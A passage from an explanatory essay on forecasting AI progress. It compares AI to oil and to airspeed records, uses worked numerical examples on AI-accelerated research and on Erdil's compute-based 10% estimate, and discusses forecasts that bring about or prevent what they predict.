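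The argument for comparing AI to oil is that some sources of AI growth can be used only once. The leading developers can't use more AI chips than the world has, and they can't keep making training runs longer. These limits resemble Hubbert's fixed total of recoverable oil, but their size is much better known. Human-written text is a weaker example, because developers have found substitutes. Astral Codex Ten concedes that nobody knows how long researchers will keep finding ways around data shortages.

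Growth can also end without a shortage. Astral Codex Ten describes how the airspeed record rose as engines advanced from propellers to turbojets and ramjets, then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. Ramjets had reached their limit, and nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor.

These comparisons fit parts of AI better than they fit AI as a whole, so a forecaster who uses only one will give too narrow a range.

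Suppose there is a 60% chance that training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a 25% chance that construction problems slow growth to twofold, and a 15% chance that better chips become the only source of growth, slowing it to 1.5-fold. A 10,000-fold increase would then take about 6, 13 or 23 years, respectively. The median is 6 years, but the average is 10 because the two slower cases take much longer.

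### AI that speeds up AI research

Solar panels contribute almost nothing to the design of better solar panels, but AI already does some of the work of AI researchers. Computer chips are a partial precedent, because *The Exponential Trick* (2015) notes that engineers need powerful computers to design more complex chips. Even so, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for half a century, without a lasting acceleration. Better tools may have only made up for the design problems getting harder.

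Whether AI research accelerates depends on which of these effects is stronger, and a small difference between them matters a lot. The table assumes that the first doubling of some ability takes four months.

| Each later doubling takes | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 20 doublings |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10% less time than the last | 26 months | 35 months |
| The same time | 40 months | 80 months |
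| 10% more time than the last | 64 months | 229 months |

After one or two doublings, the three cases are hard to tell apart in noisy data. After 20 doublings, the fastest and slowest cases are 16 years apart. In the accelerating case, even an unlimited number of doublings would take no more than 40 months, though some physical or economic limit would stop the growth first.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that AI progress has no strict speed limit. We can't test this claim with energy data, because no energy source in the record did much of the research that improved it. Prediction intervals based on past energy errors are therefore likely too narrow, especially at the early end. They also need to extend later, in case research gets harder faster than AI gets better at it.

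### Abilities without a natural unit

In 2024 Piper wrote that measurements of general reasoning were not good enough to support trend lines. METR's time horizon has since provided a trend line, though its doublings may not be equal steps.

Test scores are easy to misread in a similar way. Todd attributes some of his own low forecasts to treating equal gains in percentage points as equal progress. On a steady trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees a score rise from 2% to 4%, and later expects the same step to take it from 10% to 12%, will be far too low.

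A deeper problem is that nobody may be tracking the abilities that will matter most. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, argues this in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025). Erdil reproduces a 2016 table of what AI could do, which includes none of the abilities that seemed most important nine years later, such as programming, mathematics and answering questions. The 2016 forecast of data centre electricity similarly missed AI servers.

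Erdil accepts that extrapolation works well for tasks AI can already do to some extent. For other tasks, Erdil uses an estimate that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second, or 10^24 over 30 years (about a billion seconds). Developers passed that amount of training compute around 2023, so Erdil concludes that in many areas AI now lacks only a learning method as good as the brain's.

Erdil next estimates how much computing it would take to find such a method. Erdil puts the amount already used at 10^26 to 10^30 FLOP and the most that could be needed at 10^45, based on how much useful computation evolution could have done. If every factor of ten in between is equally likely to be enough, a thousandfold increase by 2030 covers three of the remaining 15 to 19 factors, for a 16–20% chance of success. Erdil rounds this to 20%, then halves it to allow for errors in the model. Erdil considers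 the resulting 10% conservative because developers could make up for a worse method with more computing.

This calculation does not rely on today's AI abilities, but its answer depends heavily on the assumption that each factor of ten is equally likely, which no data can confirm. It is best used to check a trend forecast. A forecaster whose trend implies almost no chance of human-level AI by 2030 should have a reason for rejecting Erdil's estimate of 10%.

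AI capability has no unit, which makes forecasts of it more uncertain in both directions. A utility can plan using only a perfect forecast of electricity sales, but even a perfect forecast of AI time horizons would leave uncertainty about what those horizons mean.

### A date instead of a quantity

Energy forecasters usually predict a quantity for a given year, such as energy use, while an AI timeline predicts when something will happen. The errors in years that Mullins reports are therefore a closer comparison than percentage errors in energy use. Among events that did happen, forecasts from numerical trends missed the date by 5.4 years on average and expert forecasts by 10. The events that experts forecast happened an average of six years earlier than predicted, but this average excludes predicted events that never happened.

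Rapid growth makes an event's date easier to predict, but if growth stops just below the threshold, the event may never happen. If a forecaster gives "never" more than a 5% chance, a 90% interval that leaves 5% on each side has no upper end. The specialists surveyed in 2026 gave a 20% chance that AGI would not arrive before 2100, so their interval would extend to at least 2100.

The date also depends on whether the forecast is about when AI gains an ability or when that ability is widely used. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) discusses a paper that treats AI as a normal technology, like electricity or the internet, but objects that AI is far less knowable. The AI Futures Project, which rejects the "normal technology" view, says its supporters expect safety concerns to delay the adoption of advanced AI, perhaps for decades.

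### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can help make itself come true. *The Exponential Trick* points out that Gordon Moore's prediction about transistors became a target that chip companies invested to meet. A forecast of powerful AI can likewise attract money for data centres, which brings the date forward. This can fail, as it did with nuclear power, where high forecasts led to reactor orders but not to enough demand for the electricity.

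A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. John Vanston, chairman of the consultancy Technology Futures, argues that the best forecasts often fail to come true because decision makers act on the warning. California's electricity forecasts, for example, influenced laws that reduced demand. In Reboot's *The future is constructed not predicted*, two people disagree about whether *AI 2027* could have this effect. One finds it too much like science fiction to persuade newcomers, while the other thinks a good story might influence them.

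Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of some AI ability by 2030 if governments don't intervene. If there is a 30% chance that warnings lead to a law that cuts the probability to 10%, the overall chance is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10%, or 38%. Both the 50% and the 38% are useful, but anyone who later scores the forecast needs to know which one the forecaster meant.

These reactions make the date more uncertain in both directions, since investment can bring it forward and regulation can delay it. They also affect all forecasts at once, so averaging a hundred AI timelines doesn't help if all the forecasters fail to anticipate the same law or investment boom.
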